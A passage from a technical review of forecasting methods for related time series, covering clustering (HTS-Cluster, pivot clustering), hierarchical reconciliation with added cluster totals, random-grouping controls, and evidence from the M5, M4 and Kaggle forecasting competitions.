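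This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 208 counties, because all the forecasts start in the same year and cover the same economic conditions. Lu also excluded two Maryland series with unusual patterns. Excluding them makes sense when looking for analogous series, but a forecaster who needs a prediction for every unit can't leave out the unusual ones, whose forecasts pooling is most likely to harm.

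### HTS-Cluster

Partial pooling needs an estimate for every unit, which takes a lot of computation in very large collections. *Efficient Forecasting of Large Scale Hierarchical Time Series via Multilevel Clustering* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a faster method, HTS-Cluster, for collections such as the expense records of thousands of businesses, where each business has several accounts that add up to subtotals and a total.

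The method first clusters the accounts, using a version of dynamic time warping that can compare histories of different lengths. It then describes each business's total by the share of its accounts in each cluster. For example, a business with three accounts in one cluster and one in another is described as 75% the first cluster and 25% the second. This helps distinguish businesses whose totals look similar but have different components.

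A forecasting model then predicts only the average series of each cluster. These forecasts are the starting point for the members, and the method tunes them to each member by mixing the forecasts of several clusters. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between series $i$ and the average of cluster $j$, that cluster's weight is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sum_{k}\left(D_{ij}/D_{ik}\right)^{2/(m-1)}}$$

The number $m$, which must be greater than 1, controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose two clusters have forecasts of 100 and 200, and a series lies at distances of 1 and 3 from their averages. With $m=2$, the weights are 90% and 10%, so the forecast for the series is 110. The last step is reconciliation.

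Han and colleagues compare the cluster's forecast to the common value in shrinkage, but the tuning restores much less of what is specific to the unit than partial pooling does. The formula contains no estimate from the unit alone, so a longer history never moves the forecast towards the unit's own trend or seasonal pattern. Before reconciliation, the forecast must lie between the lowest and highest cluster forecasts. In the example, a series that has settled at 300 can't get a forecast above 200. Scaling each series first and reversing the scaling afterwards would fix the level, but it wouldn't recover a trend or peak that no mixture of clusters shares.

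In a test on simulated data with four levels, HTS-Cluster took only 16% of the time that separate models took, but its forecasts were less accurate. Its MASE was higher at every level, by 17% at the top, 5% and 9% at the two middle levels, and 15% at the bottom. These results don't support Han and colleagues' conclusion that HTS-Cluster saves time "without compromising forecasting accuracy".

They also tested it on the M5 data and on Wikipedia page views, clustering only the lowest levels. The table shows the change in MASE compared with the same neural network without clusters.

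| | DeepAR network | LSTNet network |
|---|---|---|
| M5, lowest level | +13% | +20% |
| M5, second-lowest level | −2% | 0% |
| Wikipedia, lowest level | +6% | +10% |
| Wikipedia, second-lowest level | −2% | −4% |

Clustering made the forecasts of individual units clearly worse, but it made little difference to the subtotals one level up, or improved them slightly. This is probably because the units' departures from their cluster's average partly cancel in a subtotal. A company that needs only subtotals might reasonably accept worse unit forecasts in exchange for the speed, but they are a considerable problem for a shop that has to order each product separately.

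## Adding cluster totals to a reconciled hierarchy

A forecaster who can fit a model for every unit can add the cluster totals as extra series in a reconciliation, instead of replacing the units' own forecasts with cluster forecasts as HTS-Cluster does. Reconciliation adjusts separate forecasts of the units, the clusters and the grand total so that they add up.

### How the adjustment works

Let $b$ be the list of the units' sales and $y$ the list of all the series, totals included. The summing matrix $S$ has one row for each series, with a 1 for every unit that belongs to it. For four units in two clusters of two,

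$$y=Sb,\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the grand total and the next two give the cluster totals. Grouping the same units a second way, such as by region, only adds rows. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) notes that the same formulas still apply.

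The separate forecasts $\hat y$, known as base forecasts, rarely add up. The reconciled forecasts are

$$\tilde y=S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\hat y$$

where $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. Its diagonal contains the variance of each forecast's error, and the other entries measure how far two forecasts tend to be wrong together. The formula finds the forecasts that add up and are closest to the base forecasts, counting a change to an accurate forecast as more costly than the same change to an inaccurate one. Unlike division by fixed shares, it keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased.

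Suppose two units have forecasts of 40 and 50 and their total has a forecast of 100. If all three errors are independent and have the same variance, $W$ drops out of the formula. The calculation for the units is then

$$\tilde b=(S'S)^{-1}S'\hat y=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}140\\150\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}43.3\\53.3\end{pmatrix}$$

and the total becomes 96.7. The gap between the total and the sum of the units was 10, and each forecast has moved by a third of it.

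With unequal variances, the less accurate forecasts move further. If the error variances are 4 for each unit and 2 for the total, the units rise by 4 and the total falls by 2, giving 44, 54 and 98. If the units' errors also have a covariance of 2, the unit forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, which makes their sum less reliable. The forecasts become 44.3, 54.3 and 98.6, so the total stays closer to its original value.

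The forecaster has to estimate $W$ from past errors, which gets harder with every total added. If agglomerative clustering of 304 units keeps every merger as a subtotal, there are 607 series and $W$ has about 184,500 different entries. With only 96 months of past errors, the ordinary estimate can't be inverted, so the formula fails. The usual solution is shrinkage, which here pulls the estimated correlations towards zero. Large collections can also take a lot of memory. According to *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, the summing matrix for the complete M5 hierarchy would take about 10 gigabytes if stored in full.

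### Why an extra total can help

Part of every forecast error comes from unpredictable sales. If one shop unexpectedly sells five extra items, its cluster's total also rises by five, so for this part, the shops' errors already sum to the cluster's error. Reconciliation leaves this part unchanged and can reduce only the avoidable part, which comes from imperfect models and limited data.

Suppose the avoidable errors are independent and have variance 1 in every series. With four units and a grand total, reconciliation lowers each unit's variance to 0.80. Adding the totals of two pairs lowers it to 0.62, because a pair's total minus the forecast of one member gives a second forecast of the other. The result is the same whichever units form the pairs. Similarity between paired units can change the result only by making the pair's total easier to forecast, or by changing how its errors are related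 to those of the other forecasts.

Adding only a grand total helps little in a large collection. With 304 units, it would lower the variance by 0.3% under the same assumptions. A total adds nothing if the forecaster predicts every series by averaging its last three months, because the total's forecast then always equals the sum of its members' forecasts, leaving no gap to correct.

Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)*, prove that forecasting any extra combinations of the series, even ones with random or negative weights, can never increase the variance of the original series' errors if the forecaster knows $W$. In their simulation of 70 series with 400 observations each, the number of combinations mattered more than how they were chosen, and 300 generally worked better than 70. The gains came mainly from correcting models of the wrong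 form, and the extra combinations didn't improve forecasts from a model of the correct form, even when its parameters had to be estimated.

The choice of combinations mattered more on real data. Yang and colleagues preferred principal components to random weights there, even with many combinations, and adding more combinations didn't always reduce the error.

### Tourism and causes of death

Zhang and colleagues used the twelve clusterings described earlier to test whether cluster totals are worth adding to a hierarchy. Their tourism data count the nights Australians spent away from home each month from 1998 to 2016, with one series for each combination of 76 regions and four purposes of travel, or 304 in all. Their second dataset counts monthly US deaths from 98 causes between 1999 and 2019.

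They forecast every series with exponential smoothing and reconciled the results using a shrinkage estimate of $W$. The first forecasts used 96 months of data and covered the next twelve. They then added one month at a time and forecast again, which gave 121 test periods for tourism and 145 for deaths. Because different clusterings produce different subtotals, they scored only the units and the grand total. The table gives the average RMSSE, here scaled by the error of a forecast that repeats last year's value for the same month.

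| Hierarchy | Tourism: subtotals | Tourism: error | Deaths: subtotals | Deaths: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts, not reconciled | – | 0.6945 | – | 0.7530 |
| Units and grand total only | 0 | 0.6944 | 0 | 0.7528 |
| Existing categories | 250 | 0.6913 | 21 | 0.7501 |
| Best k-medoids clustering | about 21 | 0.6938 | about 7 | 0.7528 |
| Best agglomerative clustering | about 302 | 0.6909 | about 96 | 0.7496 |
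| All twelve clusterings in one hierarchy | – | 0.7068 | – | 0.8091 |
| Average over twelve separate hierarchies | – | 0.6902 | – | 0.7423 |

The best clustering reduced the error by 0.5% for tourism and 0.4% for deaths, compared with a hierarchy without subtotals. On tourism, all twelve clusterings reduced the average error, and ten ranked significantly better. On deaths, only five of the twelve reduced it, and even the best was not significantly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tourism forecasts improve more because the series are noisier. Trend accounts for 16% of the variation in a typical tourism series and 76% in a typical deaths series, so a total adds more information about the tourism series.

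Agglomerative clustering usually did better than k-medoids, probably because it creates many more subtotals. But the existing categories were nearly as good as the best clustering in both datasets, and for deaths they had only 21 subtotals. An organisation that already has sensible categories would therefore have gained almost nothing by replacing them with clusters.

### Comparing real clusters with random ones

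These small gains could come from grouping similar units or simply from having more totals to forecast. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the shape of each hierarchy but shuffled the units among its positions. A subtotal that had covered five similar regions now covered five random ones, while the number of subtotals, their sizes and their nesting stayed the same. They created 100 random versions, forecast the new subtotals and reconciled again. If similarity explains the gains, the real clusters should give more accurate forecasts than nearly all the random ones.

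On the deaths data, the best clustering ranked near the middle of its random counterparts. The existing medical categories were statistically indistinguishable from most of their random counterparts and significantly less accurate than three of them.

On the tourism data, the best clustering ranked first. It was significantly better than about 70 of its 100 random versions and not significantly different from the rest. The existing categories ranked fifth and were significantly better than 68 random versions.

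Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the structure of the hierarchy and not from grouping similar series. In the deaths data, there is indeed no sign that similarity helped. But there is also very little gain to attribute to the structure, since the best clustering didn't significantly improve on using no clusters.

For tourism, the conclusion seems too strong. If it didn't matter which regions were grouped together, the existing categories would rank fifth or better among 101 hierarchies only about 5% of the time. The best clustering came first, but this is weaker evidence because it had already been selected as the best of twelve on the same forecasts. If the twelve clusterings and the 100 random hierarchies were all equally good, one of the twelve would come first 11% of the time. Successive test periods also overlap by eleven months, which probably makes the differences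 look more significant than they are. Still, a clustering that beats 70 of 100 random versions provides little evidence that similarity is unimportant.

We also can't tell from ranks how much of the 0.5% gain came from each source. That would require comparing the average error of the random hierarchies with the error without subtotals (0.6944) and the error with the best clusters (0.6909). An average near 0.691 would support the conclusion about structure, while an average near 0.694 would mean that most of the gain came from similarity.

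### A simulation with known groups

To rule out missed or spurious clusters, Zhang and colleagues also ran 500 simulations of 120 series from six known groups, which differed in trend direction and in whether they peaked in odd or even periods. The average error was 0.7764 for the base forecasts, 0.5971 after reconciling the units with the grand total, and 0.5963 after adding totals for the six true groups. The true groups again ranked near the middle when compared with 100 random versions.

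They consider this perhaps their most compelling evidence, because the simulation was meant to give similarity every advantage. But the series may have been too easy to forecast individually. The seasonal peaks were between 1 and 3 units higher than the troughs, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.5, and each series had 132 past observations, so each showed its seasonal pattern clearly on its own. The trends were hard to see in one series, but even the steepest changed its level by only 0.024 over the twelve forecast periods. Shorter, noisier series with stronger trends would better test whether grouping can help when the signal is weak.

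### Averaging over hierarchies

The most accurate forecasts in the study came from reconciling with each of the twelve clusterings separately and averaging the results. This reduced the error by 0.6% for tourism and 1.4% for deaths, compared with using no subtotals. For deaths, the average was significantly better than every other method compared. The averaged forecasts still add up because each set of forecasts does. Averaging works only for the units and the grand total, since the subtotals differ between clusterings.

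Putting all the subtotals into one hierarchy gave the worst results, even worse than not reconciling. The totals were the same in both cases, so the likely cause is that the single hierarchy needs a much larger $W$ than the data can support, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. Extra totals are guaranteed to do no harm only when $W$ is known, and here the error for deaths was 7% higher.

They recommend averaging over several clustering methods so that the forecaster doesn't have to pick one. The clusters may not be necessary, though. When they shuffled the units in all twelve hierarchies for the deaths data, the average over the real hierarchies was significantly better than only one of 100 averages over shuffled ones. Using random hierarchies would save the work of clustering, but the forecaster would still have to forecast the extra totals.

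### Later evidence on which totals to add

Zhang and colleagues published the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, and they still attribute the gains to structure in the published abstract. Li, Hu and Kang (2026) partially check this claim in *REGAIN*, using the same kind of tourism data. They started with the existing hierarchy and added up to eight weighted combinations of its units. They compared random combinations, ones that were easy to forecast, and ones chosen because they improved the reconciled forecasts on past data. They used separate periods to find the combinations, decide whether to keep them, and test the final forecasts.

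Pretrained models produced the base forecasts, either for one series at a time or, with Chronos-2, for many series together. The table shows the root mean squared error over the whole hierarchy.

| Added combinations | Chronos-2, separately | Chronos-2, together | TimesFM, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 736.8 | 716.8 | 779.4 |
| Random | 736.6 | 715.9 | 779.0 |
| Easy to forecast | 736.8 | 716.6 | 778.8 |
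| Chosen for their effect | 724.9 | 674.3 | 777.6 |

Random combinations barely reduced the error. The chosen ones reduced it by 1.6% and 5.9% with Chronos-2, but by only 0.2% with TimesFM, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. So which series an extra total combines can matter a lot, at least when adding only a few totals to a hierarchy that already has many.

This doesn't support the argument that similar series make good clusters because their total is easy to forecast. Ease of forecasting was of almost no use here. Li and colleagues explain that a combination helps when its forecast error contains information that the other forecasts lack. Their combinations could also have negative weights, so some might measure the difference between two groups of regions, which no cluster total can do. A forecaster limited to ordinary clusters might therefore gain less.

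### Studies that credit similarity

Several earlier studies found that clusters improved reconciled forecasts and attributed this to the similarity of the series. Pang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Electricity Demand Forecasting by Exploring the Electricity Consumption Patterns*, argue that stable, regular series are the easiest to predict, and group customers with similar consumption to obtain such series. In two other papers, from 2018 and 2022, Pang and colleagues also clustered electricity series, including smart-meter readings and solar power. Li, Li, Lu and Panagiotelis (2019) used agglomerative clustering for causes of death. Mattera, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2023) grouped the components of share-price indexes with k-medoids.

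According to Zhang and colleagues, the two later Pang papers and the studies of deaths and share prices all found clustered hierarchies more accurate than the existing hierarchy or one without subtotals. But that comparison changes both the grouping and the number of totals, and they say such evidence can't separate the two effects. They present the random reassignment of units as a new test, which implies that the earlier studies had no random-group control. The earlier results may still be right about accuracy, but whether the choice of groups explains the improvement remains untested for electricity and share prices. For deaths, the later test counts against that explanation, and Panagiotelis co-wrote both the original study and the paper with the later test.

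The results for electricity demand could easily differ from those for deaths. Household demand is very noisy, and thousands of customers may share a few daily routines, so a cluster total could reveal a pattern that is barely visible in one household. This would make electricity more like the tourism data, where grouping did seem to help. Shuffling customers among clusters while keeping the cluster sizes fixed would show whether the grouping itself helps in a given dataset.

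Forecasters can also learn the clusters while training the forecasting model, so they don't have to decide beforehand what makes two series similar. *Graph-based Time Series Clustering for End-to-End Hierarchical Forecasting* (Cini, Mandic and Alippi, 2024) does this with a neural network whose layers correspond to the levels of the hierarchy.

### When only the total matters

Sometimes nobody needs the unit forecasts. A wholesaler may only want to know how much to order for all its customers together. It can forecast total demand directly, forecast each customer's demand and add up the results, or forecast demand for a few clusters and add those up. None of these methods needs reconciliation, but the choice of clusters matters much more, because the cluster forecasts replace the unit forecasts instead of supplementing them.

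Suppose each customer's weekly order differs from its average by a new random shock plus a carry-over from last week's shock. The carry-over is 0.8 times last week's shock for customer A and −0.8 times for customer B. The shocks are independent, with a variance of 1. Forecasting the two customers separately gives a total with an error variance of 2, since only the new shocks are unpredictable. In the combined series, the correlations between consecutive weeks cancel, so past totals don't help forecast next week's, and the error variance rises to 3.28. If both customers had a carry-over of 0.8, combining them would not increase the error variance. The orders of customers in a cluster should therefore depend on past shocks in similar ways, even if they don't rise and fall together.

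*Pivot Clustering to Minimize Error in Forecasting Aggregated ARMA Demand* (2023) proposes a method for finding such clusters. It starts by assigning the customers to clusters at random. It then takes each customer in turn, calculates how the error in the total would change if that customer moved to each of the other clusters, and makes the move that reduces the error most. In a simulation with 20 customers and four clusters, the expected squared errors were:

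| Forecast of the total | Error |
|---|---|
| Directly | 231.3 |
| Four random clusters, average of 50 tries | 202.2 |
| Four pivot clusters, average of 50 tries | 109.4 |
| Each customer separately | 102.1 |

Random clusters closed less than a quarter of the gap between the direct forecast and the separate forecasts, while pivot clusters closed 94% of it. This is the opposite of the result for deaths. In a reconciled hierarchy, a bad cluster only adds an uninformative forecast, but here it removes information that no other forecast supplies.

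The pivot algorithm may not be essential. Ordinary hierarchical clustering gave an error of 123.4 with one distance measure and 108.8 with another, so the second was about as good as pivot clustering. The simulation also favours separate forecasts, because the errors are calculated as if the forecaster knew every customer's model exactly. With short histories, the estimated models would be less accurate, and cluster forecasts could be better than separate ones.

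Results on real price data are more mixed. *Forecasting Economic Aggregates Using Dynamic Component Grouping* (Cobb, 2017) forecast consumer prices in France, Germany and the United Kingdom from twelve components, such as food, transport and health. Agglomerative clustering gave twelve levels of detail, from twelve separate components to a single total. Cobb tried six measures of similarity and several rules for choosing a level or averaging over all levels.

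The best combination overall grouped components with similar persistence (how much of one quarter's value carries over to the next) and chose the level of detail from past forecast errors. With simple autoregressions, its error relative to a direct forecast was 0.90 in France, 0.89 in Germany and 1.00 in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.91, 0.95 and 0.88 for forecasting all twelve components separately. Grouping therefore reduced the error clearly in Germany and barely in France, but increased it in the United Kingdom.

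Grouping helped most where the detailed forecasts were poor. When a larger model forecast the British components jointly, its error was 17% higher than that of a direct forecast using all twelve components, but 12% lower when they were grouped by persistence. Averaging over all levels of detail was more dependable across the three countries, although the gains were usually small. Cobb compared the groups with direct forecasts, separate forecasts and a model with a factor common to all components, but not with random groups. Part of the gain may therefore have come from averaging or from using fewer series, regardless of which components were grouped together.

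## Evidence from forecasting competitions

In most of the studies so far, researchers tested their own methods on data they had chosen. In a forecasting competition, an organiser picks the series, hides the outcomes and lets anyone enter. M5 is the most informative competition about groups of related series. In the spring of 2020, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart's 2016 sales. The results predate pretrained models like Chronos-2, but the organisers published them in detail, and other researchers have since rerun the leading methods.

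### One forecast divided among 30,490 units

Makridakis and colleagues ran 24 standard methods as benchmarks. Some forecast only Walmart's total sales and split the result among the units in proportion to their sales over the last 28 days. Others fitted a separate model to every unit and added up the forecasts. The table gives the WRMSSE.

| Benchmark | Grand total | Product in a store | All 12 levels |
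|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, total divided | 0.470 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| Exponential smoothing, units added | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Average of these two | 0.444 | 0.905 | 0.682 |
| Exponential smoothing with events, total divided | 0.350 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA, total divided | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| ARIMA, units added | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.908 |

With exponential smoothing, one model of the total did as well at unit level as 30,490 separate models, but worse over all twelve levels. The shares used to divide the total can't be the whole reason, because the forecast of the grand total doesn't use them and was still 10% less accurate than the sum of the unit forecasts. With ARIMA, the single model did better than the separate models at every level. The separate models probably missed much of the weekly pattern, since their summed forecasts were almost as inaccurate for the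 grand total as those from methods with no seasonality, which scored about 0.9.

Improving the forecast of the total did not improve the forecasts for individual units. When the organisers added special events and the days on which shoppers could use food benefits, the error for the grand total fell by a quarter, but the unit-level score barely changed, from 0.915 to 0.917. Most of a unit's error evidently came from its share of the total and its own unpredictable sales. Averaging the divided forecasts with the separate ones did help, and gave the best unit-level score of the 24 benchmarks.

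Weighting by sales value makes division by shares score better than it would if every unit counted equally. If sales arrive at random, a share estimated from 28 days of data is typically off by 19% for a product selling one item a day, but by only 4% for one selling 20. The weighting favors products with high sales value, whose shares are often more reliable. A unit that sold nothing in those 28 days gets a forecast of zero, but its weight is also zero because it is calculated from the same 28 days. If the product starts selling again, the error therefore doesn't count in the unit-level score.

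Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the 24 benchmarks on each of the 42,840 series and averaged the ranks without weights. Separate exponential smoothing models came third and the divided total came eighth. The tie at 0.915 therefore reflects the weighting of series by Walmart's sales value, and separate models probably gave better forecasts for a typical slow-selling product.

The organisers trained two kinds of machine-learning benchmark, each in a separate version with one model per unit and a pooled version with one model for all units. At unit level, a small neural network scored 0.943 when trained separately and 0.920 when pooled. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the scores were 0.940 and 0.932. Pooling helped both, although the pooled versions also received two extra inputs describing how irregularly each product sold. Even with pooling, neither method beat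 exponential smoothing applied separately to each unit.

### How the leading teams grouped the series

Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing to forecast each unit and then added up the forecasts. Most of the leaders used LightGBM, a program that builds a long sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained it on many units together, usually within business groups. The table shows the top five.

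| Place | Groups with their own models | Grand total | Product in a store | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores, store-categories and store-departments | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| 2 | Stores | 0.186 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| 3 | Unclear | 0.236 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| 4 | Stores | 0.254 | 0.886 | 0.536 |
| 5 | Departments | 0.213 | 0.897 | 0.536 |
| Best benchmark | None | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |

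The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, trained models at three levels of grouping: 10 stores, 30 combinations of store and category, and 70 combinations of store and department. Each group had a recursive model, which forecasts one day ahead and uses that forecast as an input for the next day, and a direct model, which forecasts any of the 28 days without using its own earlier forecasts. There were 220 models in total, and each unit's final forecast was the average of the forecasts from the six models that covered it, much like the averaging over several clusterings described earlier.

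The winner's overall error was 22% lower than the best benchmark's, but only 3% lower at unit level. The nine levels from store-departments upwards contain only 154 series but account for three quarters of the score, so a team could do very well by forecasting totals accurately.

The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, did this deliberately. Anderer and Li (2021), in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, describe how he forecast Walmart's total with a neural network called N-BEATS and then tuned the unit models until their sum came close to that forecast. Makridakis and colleagues describe the method as multiplying finished forecasts by a correction, but the multiplier actually entered the training. If $e$ is actual sales minus the forecast, the unit models minimised

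$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if the forecast is too high}\\ \lambda e^2 & \text{if the forecast is too low}\end{cases}$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the penalty for low forecasts and so lowers the forecasts, most of all for noisy products. With $\lambda=0.95$, the best forecast for a product that sells one item on three days out of ten falls by 3.6%, from 0.300 to 0.289. For a product that sells either 9 or 11 items a day, it falls by only 0.3%. Ordinary rescaling would lower both by the same percentage.

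Anderer settled on a multiplier of 0.95 and averaged five models with multipliers from 0.90 to 0.99. Anderer and Li later found that 1.16 would have been best for the preceding 28 days, so the right correction can change direction within a month. They acknowledge that the method accepts worse unit forecasts in exchange for better totals. Among the top 50 teams, Anderer's ranked first at four of the aggregate levels and 48th at the unit level.

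Anderer's unit forecasts look even worse without the sales weights. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that they had a lower squared error than the best benchmark on only 6.7% of series, compared with 58.5% for the winner's forecasts. This is partly because Anderer submitted whole numbers, which can't be right on average for a product that sells 0.3 items a day. Although his method came second in M5, a retailer that used it to restock shelves could easily have been disappointed.

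Alan Lahoud, who placed fifth, trained one model per department. He then rescaled the unit forecasts for each department in each store so that their average daily total matched average daily sales over the previous 28 days. If the forecasts for a department added up to 110 items a day and it had recently sold 100, every unit forecast in it fell by 9%. This corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall, but it also removes any real growth the model predicted.

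The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks and had the joint best unit-level score among the top 50. Ma and Fildes report that none of the top five trained a single model on all the units, which suggests that this was not a success for full pooling, although the organisers don't mention any grouping in their description.

Participants chose their groups partly for convenience. Anderer and Li trained a model for each store because this made it easy to train in parallel on the computers of Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest. Ma and Fildes say that limited memory on Kaggle was a common reason for dividing the data, though most participants also had other computers. The success of store-level models is therefore not evidence that products in the same store behave alike.

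### Rerunning M5 over five periods

The competition had a single 28-day test period. Ma and Fildes forecast that period and the four before it, using LightGBM with inputs from the winning entry. They trained recursive and direct models on all 30,490 units together and compared these with the approach described earlier, which uses one direct model for the 70 store-department totals and four-week shares. The table shows the WRMSSE averaged over the five periods.

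| Method | Grand total | Product in a store | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct unit model | 0.420 | 0.851 | 0.608 |
| Recursive unit model | 0.459 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| Department totals, divided | 0.315 | 0.855 | 0.563 |
| Department totals reconciled with recursive unit forecasts | 0.315 | 0.835 | 0.556 |
| Separate regression for each unit | 0.499 | 0.928 | 0.696 |

The direct unit model is the fairest comparison for the divided totals, which also came from a direct model. The divided totals were about 0.5% less accurate than that model at unit level, though slightly more accurate in one of the five periods, and their error over all levels was 7% lower. At unit level, they were 2.6% less accurate than the recursive model, which was the best at that level in every period.

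This is a much better result for shares than the older studies suggest, but the figures still give most weight to high-value products, and the shares were recent. Starting from 70 totals instead of one may also have helped, because department totals keep the differences between stores and between departments. In the competition's own test period, the divided department forecasts scored 0.885 at unit level, compared with 0.915 for the organisers' division of the grand total. The forecasting models also differed, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from the smaller groups.

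The separate regressions used prices, the calendar and events but no past sales, so their poor scores are weak evidence against local models in general.

Ma and Fildes also ran the winner's models for each group size. The results, together with those of their own models for all units, give one of the few direct comparisons of pooling and grouping on retail data. The table again shows averages over the five periods.

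| Units trained together | Recursive, unit level | Direct, unit level | Recursive, all levels | Direct, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Each store | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.618 | 0.664 |
| Each store's category | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.586 | 0.695 |
| Each store's department | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.577 | 0.735 |

At unit level, models trained on larger groups gave better forecasts. The differences were small, at just over 1% between one model and 70, but the order held in all five periods for the direct models. Decision trees can separate stores or departments themselves wherever that improves the forecasts, so dividing the data beforehand mainly leaves each model with fewer examples. However, these groups were based on business categories, and clusters based on sales patterns might have done better.

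Over all levels, smaller groups helped the recursive models and hurt the direct ones, even though both used the same groups. A forecaster who had tried only one kind of model could have wrongly assumed that smaller groups would have the same effect on the other.

### Why good unit forecasts can add up to bad totals

The unit-level scores were steady from period to period, but the scores for the grand total were not. In the last period, the direct model scored 0.188 and the recursive model 0.537. In the period before, the order reversed, with scores of 0.565 and 0.213. Ma and Fildes explain this by correlation between the units' forecast errors. If $e_i$ is the error for unit $i$, the error of the total has variance

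$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i\text{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

The variance of the total's error depends on the variance of each unit's error and the covariances between units' errors. Training a model on individual units reduces the variances but does not account for the covariances, which are far more numerous. With 30,490 equally noisy units, an average correlation of only 0.001 between errors makes the variance of the total's error 31 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

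Suppose each of 30,000 products sells one item a day on average, with independent random variation, and a model forecasts 0.97 for all of them. The mistake adds less than 0.1% to a product's squared error, which is too little to notice in any single product. But the forecast of the total is 900 items too low, while random variation would typically move the total by only 173. When a model is trained on department totals, such a shortfall directly increases its training error.

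Ma and Fildes found that the recursive model's errors were the least correlated in the period when it forecast the total well, and among the most correlated in the period when it did badly. Across all five periods, the divided department forecasts had the least correlated errors. Ma and Fildes suggest that training separate models for groups can improve forecasts of totals by making errors in different groups less alike. This fits the recursive models in the table above, but not the direct ones.

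Ma and Fildes combined the two approaches by using the department model for the top nine levels and a unit model for the bottom three, then reconciling the forecasts. With the recursive unit model, the reconciled forecasts were almost as accurate for units as that model alone and slightly more accurate over all levels than the divided totals. Reconciliation hardly changed the department forecasts, so the unit forecasts mainly provided better shares for dividing them.

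Reconciliation did not make up for poor forecasts. Fitting a separate regression to each of the 42,840 series and reconciling the results gave an error of 0.813 over all levels, worse than the 0.696 from adding up the unit regressions.

### How stable the M5 rankings are

Averaged over the five periods, the winner's combination of six models scored 0.584 across all levels, worse than the 0.563 from dividing up department totals. The combination did better only in the period that decided the contest. The fourth-placed team was surprised by its result, because its method had scored between 0.61 and 0.66 in three of the four earlier periods and then 0.535 in the last one. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings somewhat of a lottery.

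Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, measured how much luck affected the rankings. They split the units at random into two halves, ranked the top five teams on each half, and repeated this 76 times. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then ranked the top 50 teams separately on the first and last 14 days of the test period. The correlation was −0.14, so a team's rank in the first fortnight did not help predict its rank in the second. The different forecast horizons could partly explain this, since some methods may be better a week ahead than four weeks ahead.

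At unit level, however, the corresponding correlations for the top 50 were 0.93 between halves of the data and 0.74 between fortnights. The instability comes mostly from the aggregate levels, where a few series determine the score, and from combining levels whose rankings differ. M5's unit-level results are therefore much more informative than its final leaderboard about how grouping affects a single unit.

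Hewamalage and colleagues think that broad conclusions, such as the strength of decision trees, are likely to hold. The advantage of pooling at unit level seems to be such a conclusion, but the choice between store models and department models does not.

### Pooling and grouping in M4 and on Kaggle

The series in M4, held in 2018, came from many fields and were mostly unrelated, but the two best methods learned from many series together. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runner-up used decision trees to set the weights for combining several standard methods on each series. Both kept a part specific to each series. According to Makridakis and colleagues, they were about as accurate as the median of four simple statistical forecasts, so the gain from learning across unrelated series was modest.

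Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six contests from 2014 to 2018. Four covered retail sales, one covered restaurant visits, and one covered Wikipedia page views. Every winner used a model or pattern estimated from many series, sometimes alongside local models. They therefore predicted, before M5, that its winner would do the same.

The 2014 Walmart contest comes closest to the idea of sharing a pattern while each unit keeps its own level. It had 3,331 weekly series, one for each department in each store. For each department, the winner used singular value decomposition, which describes all the stores' series as mixtures of a few common patterns. Keeping only the strongest patterns removed much of the noise. The winner then forecast each cleaned series separately with methods such as exponential smoothing. Unlike a group seasonal index,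 this approach can give the Christmas pattern more weight for a store with an unusually large Christmas peak. The winner averaged several forecasts, but one model of this kind would have been enough to win.

The winner of a contest on Walmart's sales in extreme weather, which had only 255 series, estimated a smooth baseline for each series from its own data. A single regression for all series then predicted departures from the baseline on holidays, weekends and days of unusual weather. A product's ordinary sales are easy to estimate from its own history, but that history contains few holidays and storms, so pooling data across products helps to estimate their effects.

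In later contests, entrants mostly used groups as inputs to a pooled model. The winner of a 2015 contest on Rossmann drugstore sales gave the model past sales averaged by weekday and promotion status, among other inputs. In the 2018 contest on Favorita's sales, with about 210,000 series, the winner used recent averages by store, product and product class. A decision tree can use such averages to treat similar products alike without predefined clusters. It can also group a product by store for one purpose and by product class for another.

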